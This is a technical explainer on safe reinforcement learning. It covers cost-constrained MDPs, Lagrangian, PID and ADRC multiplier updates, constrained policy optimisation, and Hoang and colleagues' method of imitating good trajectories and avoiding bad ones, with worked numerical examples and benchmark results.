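# Safe reinforcement learning from good and bad trajectories

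## The cost constraint, imitation, and sorting runs into good and bad

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward for its actions and learns to favour those that lead to more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which counts things the agent should not do, and limits how much cost the agent may accumulate. Many methods turn that limit into a penalty or a rule that applies at each step. A smaller group sorts complete runs into good ones, which earned a high reward and stayed within the limit, and bad ones, which broke the limit or earned too little reward. These methods then train the agent to imitate the good runs and avoid the bad ones.

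In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued for a separate cost rather than a penalty subtracted from the reward, because nobody can work out the right penalty from a safety requirement before training starts. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They also addressed the objection that someone still has to write the cost function, and that a mistake there produces an unsafe agent just as a mistake in the reward does. Their answer, which was partly conjecture, was that people can teach cost functions through data as they teach rewards, and that a rule such as "do not strike a human" should carry over between tasks better than a reward for assembling one kind of widget.

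### A robot, its goals and a limit

In one example task, a small robot on a flat floor earns reward for reaching a goal, after which a new goal appears somewhere else. The floor also has circular hazard zones. The robot can drive through them, but each step inside a zone adds 1 unit of cost. Since the shortest way to a goal often crosses a zone, the robot can earn more reward by being less safe.

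This is close to a standard test, Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* task. At every step, the robot gains a small reward for moving closer to the goal or loses a little for moving away, and it gets a bonus on arrival. A run lasts 1,000 steps, and the first level with hazards has eight of them in random positions. The flat cost of 1 unit is a simplification. In Safety-Gymnasium, the cost of a hazard grows as the robot nears the centre of the zone, according to *Geom*, the documentation page on fixed objects.

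At step t the robot is in a state s_t (here, its sensor readings) and takes an action a_t (a push and a turn). A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory τ is one complete run, the sequence of states and actions from start to end. Its return R(τ) is the total reward along the way and its trajectory cost C(τ) is the total cost:

R(τ) = Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t)  and  C(τ) = Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t)

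The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. Benchmark scores usually omit it, as do the worked examples below, so a run with 18 steps inside hazard zones has a trajectory cost of 18.

The standard statement of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. In the notation of Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023), in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, with c_max for the cost limit, it reads:

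maximise E[R(τ)] over all policies π, subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ c_max

The symbol E stands for the average over the runs that the policy produces. These runs differ because the layout changes and the policy picks actions at random. A policy that satisfies the condition is feasible, and the task is to find the feasible policy with the highest expected return.

### Average, run or step

The limit in a CMDP applies to the average cost over whole runs, not to each run or step. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Shen and Sui, sets out seven common ways of writing a safety constraint. The three that matter here limit the average cost over runs, the cost of each run, and the cost at each step. If a robot's runs cost 10 units nine times out of ten and 100 units the tenth time, the average is 19. The robot therefore meets a limit of 25 on the average, but one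 run in ten exceeds 25. A limit of zero at each step means that the robot may never enter a hazard zone.

| Where the limit applies | Condition | The robot's result |
|---|---|---|
| Average over runs | E[C(τ)] ≤ 25 | Passes, with an average of 19 |
| Every run | P[C(τ) ≤ 25] = 1 | Fails, since one run in ten costs 100 |
| Every step | P[c(s_t, a_t) ≤ 0] = 1 for all t | Fails, since every run enters a zone |

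Other versions of the constraint fall in between. A chance constraint caps the probability that a run's cost exceeds some level. A constraint on conditional value at risk caps the average cost of the worst runs, such as the worst tenth. For this robot, that average is 100.

Convenience is a major reason why limits on average cost are popular. Expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected return, so the two are easy to add together. Wachi and colleagues connect this with Lagrangian methods, which add a weighted penalty for cost to the objective. They associate limits on the cost of every step with work on planetary exploration and medical treatment, where even one bad step may be unacceptable.

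A policy that keeps the cost of every run at or below 25 also keeps the average cost at or below 25. The reverse does not hold, as the robot in the table shows. This matters a great deal for sorting because a label compares the cost of one run with c_max, whereas the CMDP compares the average cost with c_max. The run with a cost of 100 is therefore labelled bad even though the policy behind it is feasible. Hoang and colleagues present sorting as an approach that leaves the trajectory-based constraint unmodified, and whether that is right depends largely on this difference.

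Adding up the cost also loses some information. A robot that spends 20 consecutive steps crossing one zone and a robot that clips the edges of 20 zones for one step each both end with a cost of 20, so a method that uses only C(τ) cannot distinguish them.

### Tools for imitation

The simplest way to imitate good runs is behaviour cloning, which treats demonstrations as ordinary supervised learning: given the state, predict the action that the demonstrator took. With π_E for the demonstrator's policy, the aim is to

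maximise E[Σ ln π(a|s)] over runs τ drawn from π_E

Suppose the demonstrations contain ten visits to a spot just short of a hazard zone, and the robot steered left on eight of them and drove straight on the other two. The best-fitting policy steers left there with probability 0.8. Cloning needs no reward, cost or simulator, but its weakness, as Hoang and colleagues note, is that it ignores how the world responds to actions. A cloned robot that drifts slightly off the demonstrated path reaches states that no demonstration covers, where it has little data to guide it and may drift further.

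Reversing the sign of the imitation objective to avoid bad runs breaks down because, as *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham, 2025) points out, a logarithm has no lower bound. Cutting the probability of a bad action from 0.01 to 0.0001 takes ln π from about −4.6 to −9.2, and training can keep improving the objective this way indefinitely while neglecting everything else. A label on a whole run also doesn't separate harmful steps from harmless ones. If 60 steps of a 1,000-step run are in hazard zones, the 940 harmless steps get the same label as those 60.

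Comparing frequencies helps with the blame. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the policy visits each pair of state and action:

ρ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the values add up to one. Without discounting, the occupancy measure is each pair's share of all steps. If a robot averages 20 hazard steps in runs of 1,000, 2 per cent of its occupancy is inside the zones, and a cost limit of 25 limits that share to 2.5 per cent. The average constraint of the CMDP therefore depends only on occupancy, but the limit on every run also depends on which steps belonged to which run, which an occupancy measure does not record. For example, ten runs with 19 hazard steps each can have the same occupancy as nine runs with 10 and one with 100.

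Many imitation methods train a policy until its occupancy measure resembles that of the demonstrations. They need a measure of resemblance, and the usual one is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Say that at a fork in front of a hazard policy P turns away 90 per cent of the time, while policy Q turns away half the time. Then KL(P‖Q) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), which is about 0.37. Swapping the two gives about 0.51, so the order matters. The divergence is zero when P and Q agree, and infinite if P ever does something to which Q gives no probability at all. (A reader who checks the background section of Hoang and colleagues will find the fraction upside down, which flips the sign; minimising the divergence only makes sense with the fraction as above.)

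Gong and colleagues also use KL divergence as a constraint. For an agent that has to learn from a fixed dataset and cannot try anything out, they require the trained policy to stay within the cost limit and to diverge only slightly from the policy that collected the data. The second condition matters because the data provide no evidence about what an action leads to outside the region they cover.

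All this assumes that someone can work out how frequent a pair is. In a continuous world the robot hardly ever visits exactly the same state twice, so counting is no use. A discriminator gets round the difficulty. Take equal numbers of state-action pairs from the good runs and the bad runs, and train a classifier D(s, a) to output the probability that a pair came from the good ones. If a pair makes up a share g of the good data and b of the bad, the classifier's expected score on that pair is proportional to

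g ln D + b ln(1 − D)

This is highest where g/D = b/(1 − D), which gives D = g/(g + b). Rearranging gives D/(1 − D) = g/b, so we can get the ratio of the two frequencies from the classifier's output without estimating either one separately.

In the robot's case, a swerve around a hazard might make up 0.3 per cent of the good data and 0.1 per cent of the bad. An ideal discriminator would then output 0.75, which gives a ratio of 3. Driving across open floor is equally common in both sets, so the output is 0.5 and the ratio is 1. The harmless steps of a bad run therefore don't affect the comparison. A real discriminator only approximates the ideal. With little data, a flexible network can memorise which pair came from which set, which pushes its outputs towards 0 and 1 and makes the ratios far too small or too large. Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (2016) trains a discriminator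 against the policy. Hoang and colleagues say that this adversarial training often keeps the agent below the expert's level, especially in continuous settings.

### Earlier work on failure and self-imitation

Researchers were using failed attempts for learning before they applied the idea to cost limits. In *Donut as I Do* (2011), Grollman and Billard had robots learn from people who had failed at the task. The robot tried actions near the failed attempts but avoided the attempts themselves, so its distribution over actions had a hole in the middle, like the donut in the title. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) infers a reward function from both successful and failed demonstrations, looking for behaviour that resembles the successes and differs from the failures. In *Self-Imitation Learning* (Oh and colleagues, 2018), the agent learns without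 an outside demonstrator. It stores its own past experience and imitates the actions that turned out better than it had estimated.

The 2011 and 2016 papers cast doubt on the claim, as stated, that this is the first work in imitation learning to introduce learning to avoid bad demonstrations, which Hoang and colleagues make "to the best of their knowledge". Their method does look new in combining a cost limit that helps sort the runs with a continuing supply of new runs from the agent's own policy as it improves.

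### The two test suites

Researchers test these methods almost entirely in simulation. For online learning, where the agent gathers new runs as it trains, they commonly use Safety-Gymnasium (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an enlarged successor to Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym. Its robots range from a simple point that moves and turns to a four-legged ant. They navigate to goals, push boxes, press buttons, circle, or run under a speed limit, and they may face pillars, fragile vases and moving obstacles as well as hazard zones.

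Ji and colleagues used a cost limit of 25 in their comparisons. They trained a point robot on the easier hazard version of the Goal task with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that here optimised only reward. The robot's average cost was 48.2, nearly twice the limit, so training on reward alone did not satisfy the constraint. Ji and colleagues also warn that results may not transfer well to complex safety-critical uses outside the simulator.

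The standard benchmark for learning from fixed data is DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It holds over 75,000 trajectories for 38 tasks: 21 from Safety-Gymnasium, eight from Bullet-Safety-Gym (a similar suite with shorter runs) and nine from the driving simulator MetaDrive. The team trained expert policies under a range of cost limits, then thinned out runs that had similar reward and cost. The resulting datasets suit sorting because they spread widely over both reward and cost, whereas a log from a real factory or hospital might contain few bad runs or few good ones. DSRL also offers filters that make the data harder to learn from, including one that relabels some high-cost runs with low cost and higher reward. A method that relies on those labels would then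 imitate dangerous runs.

DSRL scores each policy on normalised reward and normalised cost. Normalised reward places the policy's return on a scale between the lowest and highest returns seen for the task. Normalised cost is the policy's trajectory cost divided by the cost limit, so a value below 1 counts as safe. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) still uses the benchmark, with limits of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other two simulators, and averages over three training runs with 20 test episodes each. It states that the safety criterion concerns average cost per episode. A normalised cost of 0.8 under a limit of 10 therefore means an average cost of 8, and single episodes could still reach 30. Liu and colleagues also average over three cost limits, so a score of 0.9 could include a breach at one limit offset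 by costs well below the other two.

In a simple test of sorting, they trained one policy by cloning every run in a dataset and another by cloning only the runs within the cost limit, then compared the two on 23 representative tasks.

| Simulator | All runs: reward | All runs: cost | Safe runs only: reward | Safe runs only: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 0.34 | 2.30 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
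| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.57 | 3.35 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| MetaDrive | 0.49 | 2.09 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

Discarding the unsafe runs cut the cost sharply in all three simulators but also lowered the reward somewhat. The policy still exceeded the cost limit on four of the 23 tasks, even though every run it had copied was within the limit. It went slightly over on three of them and reached 3.25 times the limit on the fourth, a MetaDrive task. Drift into unfamiliar states would explain these violations, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. A more elaborate method that learns from bad runs is worth the trouble only if it does better than deleting them.

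Methods that estimate future cost from each state did worse in the same tests. Constraints-penalised Q-learning, one such method, reached between three and more than twelve times the cost limit on the button-pressing tasks, yet on MetaDrive it collected almost no cost and earned negative reward. Liu and colleagues attribute such swings to errors in the cost estimates. An estimate that is too low makes the penalty too weak to keep the policy safe, while one that is too high makes the policy give up reward for unnecessary safety.

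## Lagrangian methods: putting a price on cost

The most common way to train an agent under a cost limit is to charge it for each unit of cost and adjust the charge until the average cost meets the limit. The charge is the Lagrange multiplier λ. For a policy π, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = E[R(τ)] − λ (E[C(τ)] − c_max), with λ ≥ 0

The first term is the expected return, and the bracket is how far the expected cost exceeds the limit. If λ is 0.2, each unit of cost above the limit lowers the objective by 0.2. A fixed λ would again require guessing a penalty before training, so Lagrangian methods adjust λ as they measure the cost.

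### Two alternating updates

Training alternates between the policy and the multiplier. While λ stays fixed, the term λc_max is a constant and has no effect on which policy is best. The agent therefore faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with a reward of r − λc at each step, and any standard algorithm can work on it. With PPO in that role, the method is called PPO-Lagrangian, a standard baseline in safe reinforcement learning. The multiplier then moves in proportion to the excess cost:

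λ ← max(0, λ + η (Ĉ − c_max))

Here Ĉ is the average cost of the latest runs and η is the step size. For example, if the limit is 18, the step size is 0.01 and a robot's first runs cost 28 on average, the excess is 10, so λ rises from 0 to 0.10. A shortcut step through a hazard zone that earns a reward of 0.20 and costs 1 unit then has an effective reward of only 0.10. The table continues the example with invented costs that follow a typical pattern.

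| Update | Average cost | Excess over 18 | New λ | Effective reward of the shortcut step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | +10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 26 | +8 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 22 | +4 | 0.22 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 18 | 0 | 0.22 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 14 | −4 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 12 | −6 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 15 | −3 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 20 | +2 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

By the third update, the penalty for taking the shortcut outweighs the extra reward, and the robot learns to drive around the zone. By the seventh, the extra reward outweighs the penalty again, and the cost soon rises back above the limit.

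### When a price can replace a limit

Replacing a limit with a price can change the problem. Let d(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy reaches at price λ. For a feasible policy, the bracketed term in the Lagrangian is zero or less, so the policy's Lagrangian is at least as large as its return. Therefore d(λ) is never lower than the best feasible return. The lowest value of d(λ) over all prices gives the tightest bound, and its distance from the best feasible return is called the duality gap. If the gap is above zero, no price reproduces the constrained problem exactly.

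Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that a CMDP has no duality gap if rewards and costs are bounded and Slater's condition holds, meaning that at least one policy stays strictly inside the limit. The result is not obvious, because return is not a concave function of the policy's action probabilities, and non-concave problems often have a gap.

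The proof works with occupancy measures instead. Expected return and expected cost are both linear in the occupancy measure, and any mixture of two achievable occupancy measures is also achievable by some policy. Suppose one policy has a return of 8 and a cost of 10, and another has a return of 16 and a cost of 30. Then some policy has an occupancy measure halfway between theirs, with a return of 12 and a cost of 20. A graph of the best return against the cost limit therefore never falls below the straight line between any two of its points, so every point on it has a matching price. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from the theorem that a constrained problem is no harder than an ordinary one, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the right multiplier.

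However, the right price doesn't single out the policy with a cost of 20, even though it gives the right optimal value. If those three policies are the best available at their costs, they all score 4 at a price of 0.4 (8 − 4, 12 − 8 and 16 − 12). At a slightly lower price the agent prefers the policy that costs 30, and at a slightly higher one it prefers the policy that costs 10. Even a perfect learner could switch back and forth between those two.

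Neural networks add an approximation error. Paternain and colleagues also show that if a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε, the solution found through prices falls short of the true optimum by at most a constant times ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, ε is multiplied by 100. They concede that most networks in use can't represent every policy, because they output only the mean of a distribution over actions and sometimes its variance. Their convergence result for the alternating updates also assumes that the reinforcement-learning algorithm comes close to the best policy at each price.

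A small grid-world experiment illustrated both errors. The agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99 per cent probability. Computing the best policy exactly for each value of the Lagrange multiplier effectively eliminated the gap. With a single step of policy learning per value, the gap shrank more slowly, and coarser policies left a larger gap.

### Why the cost swings around the limit

In the table above, λ is highest when the cost has just come back down to 18. This happens because λ is a running total of past excesses, so it grows for as long as the cost is above the limit and peaks when the cost returns to it. The high λ then pushes the cost well below the limit, which sacrifices reward. By the time the cost is rising again, λ has fallen too far to stop it.

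*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) identifies this as integral control, a correction based on accumulated error. In the paper's experiments, a simulated four-legged robot had to press buttons under a cost limit of 200, and the cost and the multiplier rose and fell a quarter of a cycle apart. The ordinary update produced swings or slow-settling overshoot in most of the Safety Gym environments. Proofs that Lagrangian methods converge don't rule this out. They assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, so the agent may go through many unsafe policies before the multiplier takes full effect.

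A larger step size makes the multiplier react faster. In their tests it shrank the swings and eventually removed them, but it also lowered the reward, apparently because the price jumped between extremes from one update to the next. They proposed a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) rule instead:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Δ is the current excess over the limit, I is the running total of excesses, and ∂ is the latest rise in cost, set to zero when the cost falls. The three gains, written K, set the weight of each term. When K_P and K_D are zero, only the ordinary update remains.

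With K_I at 0.01, K_P at 0.02 and no derivative term, the rule gives a price of 0.30 instead of 0.10 at the first measurement in the table, where the cost is 28. At the fifth, when the cost has dropped to 14, the price is 0.10 instead of 0.18. The price therefore rises and falls sooner. A derivative term reacts even earlier. When the cost climbs from 12 to 15, it pushes the price up although the cost is still below 18.

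Stooke and colleagues tested the proportional term on four tasks, averaging four training runs for each setting. It reduced the total excess cost during training across a wide range of step sizes. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in the button-pressing task. Scaling all rewards by 10 makes the correct Lagrange multiplier ten times higher, so every gain needs retuning. To address this, they balanced the sizes of the reward and cost gradients, which made training nearly identical with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10.

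A later comparison in *Saute RL* (2022) was less favourable to PID, finding no significant difference between PID-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian even after considerable tuning. (TRPO, trust region policy optimisation, is a learning algorithm that limits how far the policy moves in each update.) On a task in which a simulated car drives to goals, PID had the lower average cost during training, 13.7 against 16.7. But its worst runs had higher costs: one run in a hundred had a cost of at least 83, against 64 for TRPO-Lagrangian. The paper's own method, which adds information to the agent's state and aims to keep every run safe, had an average cost of 0.2 with only slightly less reward. Steadier control of average cost did little to prevent high-cost runs, which a Lagrangian on average cost doesn't target.

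### A moving target and an estimate of the disturbance

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that PID gains that work on one task often fail on another. They base their alternative on active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), an engineering technique for systems that nobody can model exactly. It changes the PID rule in two ways.

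The first change replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the current cost and slides smoothly down to the limit. For a steady starting cost of 28, a limit of 18 and a tightening speed of 0.1, the target after t updates is

18 + 10 (1 + 0.1t) e^(−0.1t)

This gives about 25.4 after 10 updates, 22.1 after 20 and 18.9 after 40. The method therefore allows breaches early in training by design, because trying to close the whole gap at once makes the Lagrange multiplier jump, which leads to overshoot and further breaches.

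The second change is an observer, a running estimate of everything that moves the cost apart from the multiplier, including measurement noise and the pull of reward learning towards riskier behaviour. The method uses this estimate directly in λ to cancel these effects. The result is a PID rule applied to the distance from the moving target, with a small correction for the target's curvature. A single number, the speed of the observer, links the three gains. Zhang and colleagues derive a minimum speed for stability and estimate it from the costs seen during training, which reduces manual tuning. Their proofs use a simplified model of how cost responds to λ, and they state that the guarantees cover the average cost, not single runs.

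The abstract claims up to 74 per cent fewer violations, 89 per cent smaller violations and 67 per cent lower average cost, but doesn't name the baseline. The figures match one result, which compares ADRC with PID using PPO on the RacecarGoal task, at the best of three settings of one gain. An appendix lists the same ADRC scores for a different algorithm and task, so one of the two entries must be a mistake.

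The main PPO results, averaged over five training runs, are a better guide. The table gives the share of training runs whose cost exceeded the limit of 25, with the average cost in brackets.

| Task | Ordinary Lagrangian | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 90% (84) | 85% (69) | 50% (34) |
| CarCircle | 47% (34) | 53% (31) | 21% (19) |
| RacecarGoal | 81% (54) | 72% (49) | 47% (30) |
| RacecarPush | 58% (36) | 71% (50) | 47% (29) |

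ADRC cut the share of violating runs by 33 to 60 per cent relative to PID, and by 18 to 54 per cent relative to the ordinary update. But the average cost during training was still above the limit on three of the four tasks. PID had a higher share of violations than the ordinary update on two tasks, which supports the complaint about its gains. With DDPG and TD3, two algorithms that learn from stored experience, ADRC's advantage over PID on RacecarGoal shrank to between two and four percentage points.

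When Zhang and colleagues removed either the moving target or the adaptive observer speed, violations on RacecarGoal rose from 33 per cent to 54 per cent in one case and 65 per cent in the other. Both parts seem to matter, although two tables in the paper differ on which removal produced which figure.

They also tested finished policies on a swimming robot with a speed limit. The PID policy's average cost of 22.4 was within the limit of 25, but 28 per cent of its runs exceeded the limit. ADRC lowered the average cost to 16.8 and the share of runs over the limit to 14 per cent, with almost the same reward. The loss of reward was larger on a hopping robot. With TRPO, violations during training fell from 39 per cent to 1 per cent, but the average reward fell by a quarter.

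### Augmented Lagrangians and diffusion policies

An augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty to the linear one, so the price of cost rises as cost goes further over the limit. While the penalty is active, the effective price is λ + ρ × (cost − limit), where ρ sets the strength of the quadratic penalty. With λ at 0.10, ρ at 0.02 and a cost of 28 against a limit of 18, the effective price is 0.30. The proportional term gave the same price in the PID example, and Stooke and colleagues note that the two techniques damp oscillations in a similar way.

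*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) combines this penalty with a diffusion policy, which starts from a random action and refines it over several steps, as an image generator turns noise into a picture. The more common Gaussian policy has a single most likely action. If a hazard lies straight ahead and the robot can pass it on either side, a Gaussian policy that covers both options makes driving straight at the hazard the most likely action. A diffusion policy can represent left and right as separate choices.

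In their method, called ALGD, the Lagrangian is lower for actions with high predicted reward and low predicted cost, and the refinement steps move toward lower values. Cheng and colleagues found that the ordinary Lagrangian is jagged, because its slopes come from learned estimates of reward and cost that are poor early in training. Swings in λ then change the shape of the whole function, so the refinement becomes erratic. The quadratic term smooths the function near the cost limit.

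Experiments on Safety-Gymnasium and on locomotion tasks with speed limits compared ALGD with several Lagrangian methods and with a method that confines the agent to an estimated safe region. ALGD met the cost limit on every task and earned competitive reward. Adding the same kind of penalty to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm with a Gaussian policy, brought no consistent improvement. The gain seems to depend on combining the penalty with ALGD's more flexible policy.

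### Constrained policy optimisation

The other standard approach doesn't wait for a price to settle. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) introduced constrained policy optimisation, or CPO, which tries to satisfy the limit at every update. It uses the fact that the cost of a new policy is easy to predict if the policy differs only slightly from the current one. Starting from the current policy π_k, each update looks for the policy π with the highest predicted return subject to

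E_k[C(τ)] + (1/(1 − γ)) E[A_C(s, a)] ≤ c_max and KL(π, π_k) ≤ δ

E_k[C(τ)] is the expected cost of the current policy. The cost advantage, A_C(s, a), estimates how much more future cost action a leads to in state s than the current policy's actions do on average. The expectation averages this advantage over states the current policy visits and actions the new policy would take. The bound on KL divergence keeps the new policy close enough for the prediction to hold.

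Suppose the limit is 18. If the current cost is 16, CPO can accept a change that raises it by at most 2. If the current cost is 28 and no nearby policy is predicted to lower it by more than 4, CPO cannot meet the limit in that update, so it takes a step aimed only at lowering the cost. In practice, CPO replaces both conditions with simpler approximations around the current policy, then tries the resulting step and shortens it until the conditions hold.

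Stooke and colleagues say that CPO nearly satisfies the constraint at every update, but that its search for these updates is slow. They also note that simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better in Ray and colleagues' benchmark. In the car task from *Saute RL*, CPO's average cost of 16.8 was nearly equal to TRPO-Lagrangian's 16.7. CPO's theoretical guarantee at each update has not made training clearly safer.

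### Do these methods misstate the constraint?

Hoang and colleagues, who test their sorting algorithm SIM against several of these baselines, argue that existing methods replace the trajectory constraint with a problem that makes the cost constraint too strict or too loose at each state. They conflate the formulation of the problem with the errors that learning introduces.

The Lagrangian formulation keeps the CMDP's constraint on the expected cost of whole runs, and the zero-gap theorem shows that the right multiplier recovers the CMDP's optimal value. In the experiments by Stooke and colleagues, the multiplier update also used the measured cost of complete runs, with no estimates at single states.

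When the policy updates, a neural network called the cost critic estimates how much cost tends to follow each action, which helps determine whether the action was good. If the critic's estimates are only 60 per cent of the true future cost everywhere, a multiplier λ of 0.20 has the effect of 0.12. The measured cost then stays above the limit, and λ rises until it makes up the difference. Updating λ from measured costs can therefore compensate for a uniform error in the critic.

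The multiplier can't correct an uneven error in the critic. If the critic exaggerates the danger of wide zones and misses the danger of narrow ones, the robot makes long detours around the wide zones and drives through the narrow ones. The average cost may still end up at the limit, but the robot earns less reward than it could.

The objection is much stronger when the multiplier itself depends on the critic. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) update λ by averaging the critic's estimates over stored experience and comparing the result with a threshold. Suppose the limit is 18, the true cost is 20 and the critic's average is 12. The multiplier falls to zero and stays there while the robot keeps breaking the limit. If the true cost is 12 and the critic's average is 20, λ keeps rising although the robot is already safe. Cheng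 and colleagues list inaccurate cost estimates among the main reasons multipliers become unstable, and ALGD averages several critics to reduce the error.

ALGD also shows how a penalty can alter the constraint even if the critic is perfect. It compares the limit with the expected future cost of each state-action pair, and because the penalty is quadratic, averaging the penalties gives a different result from penalising the average cost. If two equally common situations have future costs of 8 and 28, their average meets a limit of 18, but the quadratic term still penalises the second. The comparison can also be too lenient. A robot that has already incurred a cost of 15 and has an expected future cost of 10 has an expected total of 25, which exceeds the limit, but ALGD compares only the 10 with the limit. The ordinary Lagrangian avoids this problem because the limit enters only as a constant.

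Cheng and colleagues state that the augmented version leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Under their formula, the two versions are equal only where the expected future cost is exactly at the limit, or where λ is zero and that cost is no higher than the limit. Elsewhere the quadratic term can change how actions compare, so the claim appears to need further conditions. Hoang and colleagues' objection fits this kind of local penalty well, but not a plain Lagrangian whose multiplier follows the measured cost of whole runs.

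## The labelling rule and what can be proved about it

Hoang and colleagues replace the price on cost with a label on each run. Their rule uses the cost limit c_max and two return thresholds, R_G and R_B:

- A trajectory is good if R(τ) ≥ R_G and C(τ) ≤ c_max.
- A trajectory is bad if R(τ) < R_B or C(τ) > c_max.

Suppose the cost limit is 18, R_G is 15 and R_B is 10. A run with a return of 16 and a cost of 12 is good. A run with a return of 40 and a cost of 19 is bad, because any run over the cost limit is bad, whatever its return. A run that avoids every hazard but has a return of only 8 is also bad. A run with a return of 12 and a cost of 5 gets no label, because its return is between R_B and R_G.

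Labelling a run requires only its return and total cost. The rule doesn't use estimates of future cost from each state, so a poor cost critic can't distort the labels. But the labels describe past runs, and the aim is a policy whose future runs have a high return and an average cost within the limit. Hoang and colleagues use three propositions about behaviour cloning to connect the labels to this aim.

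### Cloning with good and bad runs

Their objective rewards a policy π for making the actions in good runs likely and penalises it for making the actions in bad runs likely:

maximise w E_good[Σ ln π(a|s)] − (1 − w) E_bad[Σ φ(ln π(a|s))]

E_good and E_bad sum the terms over the good and bad runs of a starting policy π_0, weighting each run by how often π_0 produces it. The weight w lies between 0 and 1. Hoang and colleagues write it as λ, but it is not a Lagrange multiplier. At w = 1 the objective is ordinary cloning of the good runs, and at w = 0 it uses only the bad runs.

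The function φ prevents the runaway described earlier, in which training keeps pushing the probability of a bad action towards zero. Hoang and colleagues require φ to be monotone and bounded. A simple choice is φ(x) = e^x, which turns ln π back into π. Cutting the probability of a bad action from 0.01 to 0.0001 then improves the sum by 0.0099 instead of 4.6, and cutting it to zero adds only another 0.0001, so the good runs keep their influence.

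The propositions concern an ideal policy, π*, which never produces a bad run and produces good runs in the same proportions as π_0. If π_0 produced one good run twice as often as another, so does π*. Hoang and colleagues prove that if such a policy exists, it is optimal for the objective. Its good runs occur in the same proportions as in the data, which is best for cloning, as in the earlier example of the robot that steers left eight times out of ten. It also gives bad runs zero probability, which minimises the penalty.

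### Why removing bad runs helps

Proposition 1 starts from a feasible policy π_0 with average return R̄ and average cost C̄, where C̄ is at most c_max. A run counts as bad if its return is no higher than R̄ and its cost is above c_max, and as good otherwise. The claim is that π* is also feasible and has at least as high an expected return as π_0.

The proof is a calculation with averages. Let p be the share of bad runs, R_bad their average return and R_rest the average return of the others. Then

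R̄ = p R_bad + (1 − p) R_rest

Solving for R_rest and subtracting R̄ gives

R_rest − R̄ = p (R̄ − R_bad) / (1 − p)

No bad run has a return above R̄, so the right-hand side cannot be negative. Since π* produces only the remaining runs, in their old proportions, R_rest is its expected return. The same steps for cost give

C̄ − C_rest = p (C_bad − C̄) / (1 − p)

Every bad run has a cost above c_max, and C̄ is at most c_max, so this cannot be negative either. The average cost therefore stays the same or falls, so the policy remains feasible.

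Proposition 1 doesn't cover the labelling rule as Hoang and colleagues define it, because its proof uses a narrower bad set. Under the rule, a run is bad if its return is low or its cost is over the limit, but in the proof it is bad only if both are true. A run with a high return and a cost of 300 therefore stays among the runs to imitate. If all runs over the limit went into the bad set, the cost half of the argument would still work but the return half would not, because some of the removed runs could have above-average returns.

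### A six-state example

A small example in the same paper illustrates the calculation. An agent starts in state s0 and moves to s1 or s2 with equal probability. From s1 it moves to s2, s3 or s4, again with equal probability. Every path ends in s5. The environment is deterministic, and rewards and costs depend on the states visited. With a cost limit of 3, only the path through s3 exceeds it, and its return of 3 is below the average of 3.5.

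| Path | Return | Cost | Probability under π_0 | Probability under π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0, s1, s3, s5 | 3 | 4 | 1/6 | 0 |
| s0, s1, s4, s5 | 4 | 3 | 1/6 | 1/5 |
| s0, s1, s2, s5 | 5 | 2 | 1/6 | 1/5 |
| s0, s2, s5 | 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| Expected return | | | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Expected cost | | | 2 | 1.6 |

The formula gives the same gain in return, (1/6)(3.5 − 3)/(5/6) = 0.1. Under π*, the agent moves from s0 to s1 with probability 2/5 instead of 1/2. At s1 it never chooses s3, and it chooses s2 and s4 with equal probability.

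These costs assume that s4 has a cost of 2. The paper's table lists its cost as 1, but then the expected costs would be about 1.83 and 1.4, not the 2 and 1.6 given in the text. The returns are the same either way.

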